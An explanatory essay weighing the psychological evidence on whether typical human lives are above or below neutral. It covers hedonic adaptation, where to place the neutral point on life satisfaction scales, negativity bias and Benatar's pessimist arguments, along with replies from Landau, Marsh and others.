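# Are typical human lives above or below neutral? The psychological evidence on happiness baselines and negativity bias

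## What is the neutral level, and does adaptation return people to it?

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. The neutral level is the point on a scale of wellbeing at which a life, or a moment, is neither good nor bad for that person. A life whose total wellbeing is below that point is a net-negative life. Philosophers and psychologists ask whether a typical human life contains more good than bad for the person living it. The answer matters for deciding whether to have children and how much to spend on saving lives rather than improving them. Most of the evidence comes from psychological studies of how people react to good and bad events, what they say about their lives, and how they feel during the day.

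The philosopher David Benatar argues in *No life is good*, an essay published by Philosophy Press, that some lives are better than others but none is good. His reasons are that pains last longer than pleasures, most desires go unsatisfied most of the time, and even the most learned person knows almost nothing of what there is to know. Billions of people would disagree about their own lives, but Benatar replies that psychologists have shown such judgements to be unreliable.

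The psychologist Ed Diener spent much of his career collecting those judgements and came to a very different view. *Most People Are Happy* (Diener and Diener, 1996) reported that people in nearly every country with good data place themselves on the positive side of the scale, including most people with severe disabilities. Both sides appeal to hedonic adaptation, in which the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances fades.

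### What "neutral" means

Studies in this area repeatedly measure affect and life satisfaction. Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels, including their moods and emotions. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. The two can differ, since someone may feel anxious most days and still judge that their life has gone well.

"Neutral" has at least three meanings. It can mean the midpoint of a scale, such as 5 out of 10. It can mean equal amounts of pleasant and unpleasant feeling. Or it can mean the point at which living is no better for a person than not living. Much of the disagreement about typical lives comes from switching between these meanings.

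The point where pleasant and unpleasant feelings balance and the point where a life stops being worth having coincide only on certain assumptions. They coincide for a hedonist, who thinks wellbeing consists entirely in such feelings. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, point out that if 5 on a happiness scale means "neither happy nor unhappy", the hedonist's neutral level is 5. Dupret and Plant see more room for individuals to decide which score marks a life worth continuing if wellbeing instead consists in a person's own judgement of their life.

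The midpoint is especially hard to interpret in the best-known life satisfaction question, the Gallup World Poll's ladder, which runs from 0, the worst possible life for the respondent, to 10, the best possible. No rung is labelled "neutral". Suppose the worst life has a value of −*b*, the best +*g*, and the rungs are evenly spaced in value. The neutral rung is then 10*b*/(*b* + *g*), which equals 5 only if the worst life is as bad as the best is good. Benatar thinks the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good. If whole lives follow the same pattern, the neutral rung is above 5. For the neutral rung to be 2, the best possible life would have to be four times as good as the worst is bad.

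### The hedonic treadmill

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed in 1971 that people adapt to everything. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) traces the idea to Harry Helson's theory of perception. In Helson's model, a person judges each stimulus against an adaptation level, which is a weighted geometric mean of past stimuli. A suitcase that feels heavy to someone used to lifting light objects will feel light to them after a month of moving furniture.

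Brickman and Campbell applied this idea to pleasure. An experience feels good or bad depending on whether it is better or worse than the adaptation level, but it also becomes part of the average that sets that level, and so shifts it. A pay rise feels good until the new salary becomes the standard. People would therefore need constant improvements to stay happy, hence the image of a treadmill.

If feeling depends only on the gap between the present and an average of the past, as the theory holds, the gaps roughly cancel over time and everyone's long-run affect is close to neutral, whatever their circumstances. A hedonist who accepted this would have to say that nearly all lives have a value near zero, which contradicts both Diener and Benatar. But nobody had measured this neutral average; it followed from defining the adaptation level as the point at which a stimulus evokes no response.

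In a famous 1978 test of adaptation, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 Illinois lottery winners, 22 people from the same neighbourhoods who had not won, and 29 people left paraplegic or quadriplegic by accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things such as eating breakfast.

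This study's numbers do not support the idea that fortune and disaster soon stop mattering, though psychologists often retold the study as proof of it. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2009; first published in 2006) recalculated the gap between the accident victims and the comparison group as about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (Replication Index, 2026), a textbook chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, adds that the samples were small, the winnings were mostly modest, and nobody ever replicated the study. The study also compared different people at a single moment, so it could not show how happy anyone had been beforehand.

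Diener and colleagues proposed five revisions to the hedonic treadmill theory. The most important for typical lives is that set points, the levels of happiness to which people tend to return, are not neutral. In the research they drew on, about three quarters of samples had affect balances above zero, and most people scored above neutral even in groups as different as the Amish, the Maasai of East Africa and the Inughuit of Greenland. Set points also vary from person to person, partly for genetic reasons. One person may have several, since pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. Set points can also change. Among Germans whom researchers followed for 17 years, 24% ended at a significantly different level from where they began. Finally, people differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

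Evidence that people return to their baseline therefore doesn't show how high that baseline is. A person could return reliably to a miserable baseline, or have a happy one and never recover from a bereavement.

### How far people adapt

Studies that follow the same people for years disagree about how quickly and fully people adapt to some life events. The British panel data in *Back to Baseline in Britain* (2012) show rapid and complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child, but not to unemployment. In the German data that Diener and colleagues used, however, divorce had a lasting effect, and widowed people took about eight years to recover most of their former satisfaction.

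Unemployment is the clearest case of people failing to adapt. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), a study of more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years, people did not fully return to their old level of satisfaction even after finding work. According to Schimmack's chapter, that finding did not hold up in studies with better controls, which found that satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and recovers when they find a job. This still counts against the treadmill theory, because recovering once unemployment ends is not the same as adapting to it.

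The same distinction helps explain the findings on disability. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 older Europeans from the point at which they first had trouble with a daily activity such as dressing or washing. People whose difficulty passed returned to their earlier wellbeing, while those whose difficulty lasted declined markedly and adapted much less. In earlier panel studies, people certified as fully disabled similarly reported life satisfaction 1.2 standard deviations below their own previous level. Many of these participants were old and in failing health, as Schimmack notes, so the results may not apply well to a healthy person disabled at 25.

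The boost in satisfaction from a good change sometimes fades almost completely. In a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace their cardboard and tin shacks. They became more satisfied with both their housing and their quality of life. The gain in housing satisfaction lasted, but the gain in satisfaction with quality of life disappeared within about 28 months.

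Other recent evidence fits partial adaptation. *Navigating life's twists and turns* (2025) found that life events were less strongly linked to wellbeing the longer ago they had happened, though it surveyed people only once and so could not track changes within individuals. National averages also change. The World Happiness Report (2026) compared 136 countries with their own levels in 2006–2010 and found significant gains in 79 and significant losses in 41.

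### Is the baseline above neutral?

Diener and Diener drew on almost 1,000 representative surveys from 43 nations. On a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral, 86% of the national averages were above neutral, and only India and the Dominican Republic fell below it. The mean across nations was 6.33, and they described people as "just mildly happy".

They also asked friends and relatives to rate the same people. In one sample of 222 students, 63% scored above neutral on a standard life satisfaction scale when they rated themselves, and 84% did when people who knew them rated them. This is some evidence that the students weren't exaggerating their satisfaction, although friends mainly see how a person behaves around others. The friends also used the same scale with the same midpoint, so their ratings can't show whether that midpoint is truly neutral.

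Diener, Kanazawa, Suh and Oishi (2015) argued in *Why People Are in a Generally Good Mood* that nearly everyone has a positive mood offset, a tendency to feel mildly good when nothing significant is happening, and that it holds even in very hard circumstances. But a person can feel mildly good at quiet moments and very bad at others, so even if the claim is true, it does not establish whether typical lives are above or below neutral overall.

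A measure of the balance between positive and negative feelings comes closer to what is needed. The World Database of Happiness, under *Study Diener et al. (2018)*, reports that of 1,468,274 people, 74% had felt more positive than negative the day before, and 18% more negative than positive. People said yes or no to two positive items (smiling or laughing a lot, and enjoyment) and three negative ones (sadness, depression and anger). The score is the share of positive items they reported minus the share of negative ones. Someone who reported only enjoyment and sadness would score ½ − ⅓ and count as positive. The items leave out physical pain and boredom, and they don't measure how intense a feeling was. The 74% is evidence that good feeling predominates, but the exact figure depends partly on the scoring.

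On life satisfaction, however, only 47% of respondents in the same survey put their life above 5 on the ladder, and only 33% did in the least happy fifth of nations. *Revisiting "Most People Are Happy"* (2018) concludes that most people are above neutral in affect balance but not in life satisfaction, and that in extremely bad circumstances most are below neutral in affect as well. The 1996 claim about life satisfaction therefore did not hold in a sample that included many more poor and troubled countries. Simpler questions still get positive answers, as in Ipsos' *Happiness Report 2026*, where 74% of people across 29 countries called themselves happy.

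### Where to put the neutral level

The 47% figure seems to count against the optimists only if 5 is neutral on the ladder. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill cites two small studies that found a much lower neutral point, 0.6 in Ghana and Kenya and between 1 and 2 in Britain. Dupret and Plant have since collected eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82.

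Most of that spread comes from how the question is worded. In one British pilot survey, the average answer was 5.30 when people were asked where the balance lay between satisfied and dissatisfied, and 1.26 when they were asked at what score life is no longer worth living. The 0.56 comes from asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point on the ladder life is worse than dying, and the 6.05 from a question about the minimally acceptable level for living an extra year.

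Whether someone would rather die and whether their life is below neutral are different questions. A person may want to go on living for their children's sake, or from fear of death, when their own life is no longer good for them. Benatar holds that a life can be bad without being bad enough to end, so he could accept 0.56 as an estimate of when people would rather die and deny that it is the neutral level. If 0.56 were the neutral level on the evenly spaced ladder described above, the best possible life would be about 17 times as good as the worst is bad. It seems likelier that respondents took the bottom rung to mean something milder than the worst possible life, or that they were answering a question about death and not about the balance of good and bad.

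An example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose ladder scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 2.6, which is close to the world's answers in 2020.

| Neutral level | Where the figure comes from | Share of people below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | Worse than dying (Ghana and Kenya) | 4% |
| 2.00 | Trade-offs between length and quality of life (Britain) | 12% |
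| 2.82 | Average of eight estimates | 19% |
| 5.00 | Midpoint of the ladder | 48% |
| 6.05 | Minimally acceptable for an extra year (probably Britain) | 64% |

Nobody's life differs between the rows. The ladder answers are equally compatible with net-negative lives being rare and with their being the majority.

Where the neutral level lies also affects practical decisions. Dupret and Plant consider someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Saving that life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points of wellbeing if neutral is 5, but 150 if neutral is 2. They think 5 is arguably too high, because it implies that extending the lives of a great many people would be bad for them. They think 0 is arguably too low, because no life could then be bad. They also admit that picking a number in between lacks a theoretical justification. Averaging the eight estimates does not provide one, because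 the estimates use several meanings of "neutral".

### What adaptation does for each side

Optimists argue that most people have a good baseline and that adaptation eventually returns them to it after misfortune, so even unlucky lives are mostly good.

Benatar draws the opposite lesson in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). When someone's condition worsens they are dissatisfied at first, but then they adjust their expectations to fit. Their satisfaction follows recent changes in wellbeing more closely than it follows the actual level. A person in a lastingly bad condition will come to call it tolerable, and so adaptation hides how bad conditions are. (His appeal to the Pollyanna principle, the tendency to recall, judge and expect things more favourably than the facts warrant, is a separate argument.)

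Suppose first that only feelings matter. If a paralysed person's pleasant feelings return, so has their wellbeing, and adaptation hides no remaining loss. Benatar's argument then works only where people's judgements of their lives recover but their feelings do not, which may happen. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argues in *Is Happiness Relative?* that contentment depends on comparison with a standard, which can shift, whereas affect depends on innate needs, which do not adjust to all conditions. In Kohler and Vanhoutte's study, the onset of disability lowered life satisfaction by 0.11 standard deviations and worsened depression scores by 0.27, the pattern he would predict. But those effects are modest, and a hedonist can avoid the problem by relying on measures of affect, where people around the world give more favourable answers than they do on the ladder.

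On this view, the optimists' argument also has a gap, because the time people spend recovering counts. Suppose a bereavement lowers someone's wellbeing from 7 to 5, and the effect fades steadily over eight years. The total loss is ½ × 2 × 8 = 8 point-years. Living at 7 offsets that loss in a little over a year and a half if neutral is 2, but takes four years if neutral is 5. Adaptation limits the loss, but whether the life is above neutral overall depends on how far above neutral its baseline was. After long unemployment or lasting disability, people may never recover.

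Benatar's argument is much stronger if health, knowledge or achievement also count towards wellbeing, whatever a person feels about them. Someone who has gone blind and is cheerful again still cannot see, and their cheerfulness is poor evidence about that part of their wellbeing. The optimist can then claim only that adaptation restores one component of a good life.

But adaptation hides gains as well as losses. The families in Latin America still had their houses after their overall satisfaction fell back, so on this view they were better off than their answers suggested. Anyone who uses adaptation to discount contentment among the badly off must also use it to discount indifference among the comfortable. A hidden loss also need not put a life below neutral. Benatar grants that people could exaggerate the quality of lives that are still good, and he offers further arguments that life is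 bad. For knowledge, he measures how far people fall short of knowing everything, but a life can be far from perfect and still well above neutral.

Some disability research suggests a better version of Benatar's argument. Schimmack's chapter describes a 2014 study by Kathleen Bogart in which people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who had acquired one. The number of years since onset mattered less than whether the disability was present from birth, which is hard to explain by gradual adaptation. Schimmack's explanation is that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, so they have no lost ideal to mourn. All humans are in the same position with ageing, fatigue and the need to sleep for a third of their lives. Benatar says people tend to overlook bad features common to everyone when they assess their own lives. This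 requires only that people take their standards from the lives around them, not that they adapt. But people with such standards would say they were content whether the shared limits made human life slightly worse than it might be or put it below neutral.

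## If bad is stronger than good, do lives contain more bad than good?

Psychologists have also compared how strongly people react to good and bad events of the same size, and at first sight their findings favour the pessimists. Negativity bias is the claim that bad things have stronger psychological effects than equally good things. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), the standard statement of this claim, reviews research on marriage, learning, memory, health and many other topics.

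Baumeister and colleagues argue that when good and bad are present in equal measure, the bad has the stronger psychological effect. A stronger effect can be larger, more consistent, more varied or longer lasting. This does not show how much good and bad a life contains, and they think many people are happy because good events far outnumber bad ones in their lives.

### What the studies measured

In one of the studies they review, people reported daily for two weeks on how their spouses behaved and how satisfied they were with the marriage. Displeasing behaviour accounted for 65% of the variation in satisfaction that these reports could explain, and pleasing behaviour for 25%, although pleasing acts were about three times as common. The psychologist John Gottman, who filmed couples talking, proposed that a marriage will last only if good interactions outnumber bad ones by at least five to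 one.

Diary studies also suggest that bad events affect people more than good ones. In one, a bad day lowered people's wellbeing the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine winning or losing the same sum of money, people expected the loss to upset them more than the gain would please them.

The 65% measures how well differences in displeasing behaviour predicted differences in satisfaction. If every spouse had been equally affectionate every day, affection would have explained none of those differences, however much joy it brought. Gottman's ratio is a condition for a marriage to survive, and a couple may divorce even though their time together was more pleasant than not. These figures therefore don't measure how many times worse a bad event feels than a good one.

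Baumeister and colleagues also cite the 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims as evidence that the effects of bad events wear off more slowly than those of good ones. They admit that nobody can show that winning the lottery is as good as being paralyzed is bad.

Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, also published in 2001, left slower adaptation out of their version of the bias because they thought there was too little evidence for it. Their version has four parts. Bad things have more impact than good things of the same objective size. They also get worse faster as they approach than good things get better. People have a richer vocabulary and a wider range of responses for bad things. People also judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts, as when a cockroach touches a good meal, which Rozin and Royzman call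 negativity dominance. If losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good, someone who does both and feels worse off overall is showing negativity dominance.

Rozin and Royzman consider negativity dominance the most robust of the four forms of negativity bias, but it doesn't obviously support the pessimist's view. If it applies to whole lives, people will rate their lives below the sum of their good and bad moments, so a low rating is weaker evidence that the moments were bad. They also hold that negative events are much rarer than positive ones.

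### From "stronger" to "more"

A pessimist could combine negativity bias with three of Benatar's claims:

1. Bad things affect people more than equally good things.
2. The worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good.
3. Pains last longer than pleasures: there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure.
4. Harm can come in an instant, while benefits take time and effort.
5. Therefore lives contain more bad than good.

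In his Philosophy Press essay, Benatar supports the second premise by imagining an offer of an hour of the most sublime pleasures possible in exchange for an hour of the worst pain possible. He expects almost everyone to refuse. That seems right, but the offer compares extremes, and most hours of most lives are nowhere near either. Rozin and Royzman cite evidence that negative events outweigh positive ones only when both are strong, so the premise could be true and still make little difference to ordinary experience.

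Trisel replies in *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering* that most people don't have chronic pain. One might add that contentment can last for years. Benatar answers, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, that contentment is not the same as chronic pleasure and that discontent can last just as long. But a hedonist has to count contentment as a good feeling, even if a mild one. If contentment and discontent can both last, we need to know which people have more of.

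Benatar supports the fourth premise with examples of sudden loss. A person can lose an eye in seconds, and a stroke can destroy a lifetime of learning, but no event gives anyone sight or learning as fast. These examples show that people are vulnerable to such harm, but not how often it occurs.

Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, makes this distinction, accepting the asymmetries but rejecting the conclusion. Landau imagines a woman called Anna whose life contains many powerful pleasures and only a few weak, brief pains. Each unit of bad may affect her more than each unit of good, and she would turn down Benatar's offer, but her life is still more pleasurable than painful. The world may also contain more potential bad than potential good without more bad than good happening to Anna. Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, summarises a similar "moderate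 optimism" defended by the philosopher Olivier Massin, on which bad may be stronger than good but there may be more good in many domains.

A single life like Anna's is enough to refute Benatar's claim that no life is good, but it isn't evidence about typical lives, because Landau stipulates that she has little pain. The pessimist still needs the premise that bad experiences are common or severe enough to outweigh the good ones, and the optimist needs evidence that they are not.

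### How bad would the bad hours have to be?

Suppose someone is awake for 16 hours. They feel mildly good (+1) for 12 of them, neutral (0) for 3, and bad (−*x*) for 1, on a scale where an hour at −1 cancels out an hour at +1. The day's total is 12 − *x*, which is negative only if *x* exceeds 12. If the bad hour is five times as intense as a good one, the total is still +7.

The threshold of 12 is the ratio of good hours to bad ones, so it falls quickly as bad hours become more common. A person with 8 good hours, 4 neutral and 4 bad has a threshold of 2. If the bad hours are five times as intense as the good ones, the day totals 8 − 20 = −12. The same negativity bias is therefore compatible with both a good day and a very bad one. Most people in surveys report more positive than negative feelings, which makes the first day look more typical, but those surveys did not measure intensity.

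Severe suffering could make a life net-negative even if most of its days were good. Benatar notes that the worst parts of a life often come late. For the first person above, whose bad hour counts as −2, an ordinary day is worth +10. Sixty years of such days would outweigh a final year with every waking hour at −37, but not at −38. If the agony lasted only a month, each waking hour would have to be worse than −450 to outweigh those years. It isn't absurd to think that the worst illnesses are 38 times as bad as mild contentment is good. How often such suffering makes a life net-negative depends on how many people suffer that badly and for how long, which we can't infer from negativity bias.

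The example also helps separate different things that "stronger" can mean. The number of bad hours measures how often bad occurs, and *x* measures how intense it feels. Later effects, such as a quarrel at lunch that spoils the evening, are included in the evening's scores. How much an hour of suffering should count morally is an ethical question that mood diaries and experiments cannot settle.

Confusing these leads to double counting. Suppose someone scores the bad hour at −5 because it felt five times as intense as a good one, then multiplies by five because bad is stronger than good. The hour now scores −25, and a day worth +7 becomes a day worth −13, even though the −5 already included the extra strength. Similarly, the finding that bad days carry over doesn't justify lowering Monday's score further if the total also includes Tuesday's hours.

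A multiplier makes sense when the original figure doesn't measure feeling. If losing $50 hurts twice as much as winning $50 pleases, one can double the losses once to convert dollars into feelings. A multiplier might also be needed if people use rating scales unevenly, so that a reported −1 is worse than a reported +1 is good. Either correction requires evidence about the particular scale, and a general finding that bad has larger effects than good isn't enough.

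The philosopher Adam Shriver gives pain extra weight in another way. As Corns explains, Shriver argues that pain and pleasure contribute asymmetrically to wellbeing because unpleasant feeling is intrinsically connected to motivation and pleasant feeling is not. This need not be double counting, since it concerns how much a feeling of a given intensity matters to a person's wellbeing. If pain mattered twice as much as pleasure of the same intensity, the first day would become net negative once *x* passed 6. But Shriver uses the negativity bias as key evidence that pain and pleasure work differently, so his argument is weaker if the bias is poorly supported.

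### Is there a single negativity bias?

Corns thinks psychologists should reject the general claim that bad is stronger than good, because it is too ill-defined to test. Baumeister and colleagues treat a thing as strong if people remember it, agree about it, take many steps to avoid it or learn quickly from it, or if it predicts how long a marriage lasts. These measures can give conflicting results. Baumeister and colleagues also count slower, more elaborate processing of bad information as a sign of its strength in one place and faster processing as a sign of its strength in another, so neither result could count against the hypothesis.

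A fair test also has to compare bad and good things of equal size, and Corns doubts that researchers can do this while "good", "bad" and "strong" are so loosely defined. When a bad event has the larger effect, the researchers may just have chosen a bad event that was bigger than the good one. Many experiences are also mixed. Criticism of a draft, for example, can be unpleasant to read and very useful. In one study that psychologists cite as evidence of the bias, the "good" stimulus was a sugary substance that participants said tasted unpleasant.

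Corns also distinguishes the claim that bad events have stronger effects on the mind from the claim that bad states of mind have stronger effects on other things. The difference matters for wellbeing because a bad mood can influence thinking more than a good mood does without being more unpleasant than the good mood is pleasant. In one experiment that Baumeister and colleagues describe, researchers put people into good and bad moods that were about equally far from neutral, and only the bad mood changed their stereotypes of other ethnic groups.

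When bad things do have larger effects, it may be because they are surprising, informative or momentous, rather than because they are bad. People expect hugs from a partner but not insults, so an insult may make more of an impression because it is a surprise. Learning that someone is a liar may be more informative than learning that they are kind. Traumas are momentous, and Corns suggests that epiphanies and revelations may be their positive counterparts.

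Rozin and Royzman accept that rarity and information explain part of the bias, but they doubt that these explain all of it. They cite an experiment in which a person who behaved very intelligently once and stupidly three times still came across as intelligent, because brilliance is rarer and more revealing than a stupid mistake. But heroic acts are about as rare as murders, and when they asked a few hundred students how many lives a murderer would have to save, at risk to his or her own, to be forgiven for one killing, the median answer was 25.

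If bad events are stronger than good ones partly because they are rarer, that undermines the pessimist's inference to the same extent, since bad events would lose some of their extra power if they became more common. Baumeister and colleagues raise the possibility that good events might be the rare and powerful ones for people living in harsh and desperate times. If so, we couldn't assume that bad events are as strong in a life full of misfortune as they are in studies of comfortable Americans.

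Baumeister answered some of these objections in an interview with Farsides (2020), *'Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things'*. He agreed that the thesis depends on comparing good and bad events of equal magnitude, and said that laboratory researchers had found clever ways to do this. In one experiment, children either received a marble for each correct answer or lost one for each wrong answer. He also argued that findings from so many fields and methods are unlikely to be due to chance, which should have produced just as many results showing that good is stronger.

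The marble experiment is a good reply to the worry about equal sizes, but it was a study of learning, and children can learn faster from losses without the losses making them unhappier overall. Rozin and Royzman say that even simple gains and losses of money did not reliably produce a negativity bias in their own unpublished data. They found better evidence in experiments with possessions, where people often want about twice as much to give up an object as others would pay to get it. Baumeister's point about chance is harder to dismiss, and it is hard to believe that all these asymmetries are illusions. But if studies in different fields measure different things, their agreement doesn't establish a single law, let alone how much more heavily to weigh the bad in a life.

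Corns allows for narrower hypotheses, such as that unpleasant states take up more attention than pleasant ones, or that people remember events better if they judge them to be negative. Psychologists could test these, and some may well be true, but none is about how much good or bad feeling a life contains.

### How much happiness outweighs suffering?

Some people think suffering should count for more even after allowing for its intensity. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people weigh happiness against suffering and judge the value of populations. In the first, Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought about 76% would have to be happy for the world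 to be better than no world at all. Other participants imagined that everyone alternated between the two states, and thought people would have to be happy about 75% of the time. Both groups therefore required roughly three times as much happiness as suffering.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love. A later experiment therefore used mild feelings and described them as exactly equal in intensity, so that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the whole experience neutral. The averages fell to 62% of people and 60% of the time, and the most common answer was 51%. Part of the original gap therefore seems to have come from intensity. The rest looks like moral weighting, since participants had accepted that the people in this world would consider an experience positive if it had even slightly more good time than bad. Judged by what is good for the person living it, a life in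 that world that was happy 55% of the time would already be above neutral.

Participants were in effect setting a threshold, and the experiments didn't measure how many actual lives would meet it. In the first day described above, 12 of the 13 hours that weren't neutral were good, or 92%. If the feelings were equally intense, that day would meet even the strictest of these average thresholds. If suffering were given a moral weight of three, the bad would outweigh the good once *x* passed 4 instead of 12, so the result would still depend on how bad the bad hour was.

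An earlier pilot by Rozin and Royzman produced a much more extreme answer. They asked 14 students whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and even the most willing student would have required 800 minutes of pleasure. But many people object to hurting one person for another's enjoyment, however great the enjoyment, so the result is a poor guide to how pain and pleasure balance within one life.

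Caviola and colleagues found no asymmetry when they asked about adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant the world would be equally good, participants gave an average of 5.06 for adding someone extremely happy and 3.08 for adding someone extremely unhappy, which are almost the same distance from 4. The extra weight people give to suffering therefore varies with the question, from about threefold to none, so a pessimist who uses a particular weight has to defend it on other grounds.

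## Can people's reports that their lives are good be trusted?

Most people around the world report more good feeling than bad, but in *Better Never to Have Been* Benatar gives three reasons to distrust what people say about their own lives. The first is that adaptation can hide losses. The second is the Pollyanna principle, people's general bias towards the positive. The third is that people judge their lives by comparing them with other people's, and so overlook whatever is bad in every life.

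### The Pollyanna principle

The psychologists Margaret Matlin and David Stang described the Pollyanna principle in a 1978 book, naming it after the cheerful heroine of a children's novel. They gathered evidence that people recall pleasant words and events more readily than unpleasant ones. Benatar argues that this bias in memory, along with a similar bias in expectations, leads people to rate their lives too highly.

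Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, describes several related biases. People revise their beliefs less after bad news about their own prospects than after good news. They commonly think they are happier than most people. Many, including some atheists, feel that misfortunes happen for a reason. The Beatles' original drummer, who lost his place before the band became famous, is apparently glad he lost it.

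Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Recalling more good events than bad is a mistake only if memory exaggerates the difference. Rozin and Royzman think good events are much more common. If so, people with accurate memories would also recall more of them. And if most people think they are happier than most others, they may be underrating other people's happiness rather than overrating their own.

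The size of the bias also matters. Landau points out that psychologists usually describe these illusions as mild, so people who call their lives excellent probably have lives that are good or very good. That is enough to answer Benatar's claim that no life is good, but it is less reassuring about the many people who put their lives near the middle of the scale.

How much overstatement matters depends on where neutral lies. In the earlier example of ladder scores with a mean of 5.1, about 19% of people are below neutral if neutral is 2.82, Dupret and Plant's average. If everyone overstates their position by one point, the true share is 31%. The average person would be below neutral only if people overstated by more than 2.3 points. But if neutral is 5, an overstatement of just over 0.1 would be enough to put the average person below it.

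### Judging by comparison

Benatar argues that people judge their lives by comparing them with other human lives. Someone who lives to a hundred seems to have done well only because most people die sooner. Similarly, everyone is regularly hungry, thirsty, tired, itchy, or too hot or cold, and people dismiss these discomforts as minor. Benatar suggests that a species that had never experienced them would take them more seriously.

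Landau replies that we can also imagine much worse lives, in which people live for only a few minutes or know as little as worms do. He adds that distance from the best imaginable condition is a poor test of whether a condition is good. Warren Buffett is much closer to owning nothing than to owning everything on Earth, but he isn't poor.

People don't seem to judge their lives only against their neighbours' either. If they did, average life satisfaction should be similar everywhere, but people in troubled countries report much lower satisfaction. Landau similarly argues that if an epidemic left everyone in pain, people would probably rate their lives lower even though nobody had fallen behind anyone else. He also sees a tension between Benatar's arguments from comparison and adaptation. If comparison determines people's ratings, winning the lottery should change the winner's rating, because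 it changes how they compare with others. But the argument from adaptation relies on that rating returning to its earlier level.

None of this rules out a blind spot for ills that all humans share. Comparing countries can't reveal it, because people in all of them would have it. Such a blind spot would lead people to overrate their lives, but we still wouldn't know by how much, and often being thirsty for half an hour before lunch makes most lives only slightly worse.

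### From unreliable reports to bad lives

Marsh considers the worst case for the optimist, in which people would think their lives were good even if those lives were bad. Some cases suggest this could happen. Bob Shoemaker spent eight years as a prisoner in Vietnam, three of them in solitary confinement, and his captors tortured him severely. He says he would not now remove the experience from his life. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, often say they are happy.

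These people may be right about their lives, but even if they are wrong, Marsh argues, it doesn't follow that their lives are bad. People in a perfect computer simulation would believe they weren't in one, but that gives us no reason to think we are in one. Similarly, if people would call their lives good no matter what they were like, their saying so isn't evidence that their lives are either good or bad.

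To show that lives are bad, Benatar needs to count the good things as carefully as the bad. Marsh compares his approach to proving that the Earth is mostly brown and grey by listing deserts, rocks and the English sky while leaving out the oceans. Benatar observes that billions of people want to be younger, cleverer and richer than they are. Marsh replies that it is just as easy to list desires that people satisfy, such as the desires of billions to talk to their friends, listen to music and eat good meals.

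Marsh doesn't conclude that most lives are good, however. He presents a dilemma as a serious possibility. Either people are often poorly placed to judge how well lives go, or they can judge, and many lives, though not all, are so mixed that they are neither good nor bad overall. He thinks both possibilities raise a problem for prospective parents. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that having a child is usually permissible because one can reasonably expect the good in the child's life to significantly outweigh the bad. If we can't judge lives, we can't reasonably expect this, and if many lives are so mixed, the good often won't significantly outweigh the bad.

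The biases alone don't show that people's reports are uninformative or that their lives are close to neutral. Bathroom scales that read about two kilos too heavy are still useful to someone who knows roughly how far out they are. Reports of how good life is may be similar if people's illusions are mild. A life can also be very mixed without being close to neutral. One with 100 units of good and 60 of bad contains a great deal of suffering but is still 40 units above neutral.

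Landau also responds to the worry that we can't judge lives by arguing that the research Benatar uses is about how people judge themselves, so bias in those judgements wouldn't show that we are wrong about others. One might object that we have to rely on what other people tell us about their lives, but Landau answers that the research concerns things anyone can check, such as a person's health, knowledge, or chances of finding a well-paid job.

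This reply works best if such things are what make a life good. An outsider can see that a colleague has friends and good health, but usually has to ask her whether she enjoys her days. Outsiders who overlook fatigue in their own lives will probably overlook it in hers too. Still, outsiders have less reason to flatter her than she has to flatter herself. In the study of 222 students described earlier, friends and relatives gave more favourable ratings than the students did.

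### Asking about the present moment

Experience sampling, which signals people at random moments and asks about their experience just then, avoids some of these problems. Looking back requires people to remember many moments and combine them into one judgement, which they do badly. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman found that patients remembered a colonoscopy mainly by its worst moment and its last few minutes, and that its length made little difference. With experience sampling, a person whose phone buzzes on the bus only has to notice how the ride feels, and researchers can combine the reports later.

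Benatar can less easily dismiss people's reports of how they feel at the moment. Marsh quotes him as saying that people can't be mistaken about whether their current experience is positive or negative. The philosopher Dan Haybron thinks they can be, because moods such as anxiety are hard to notice even while they affect everything else a person experiences. So experience sampling removes most errors of memory, but it may still miss some unpleasant feelings.

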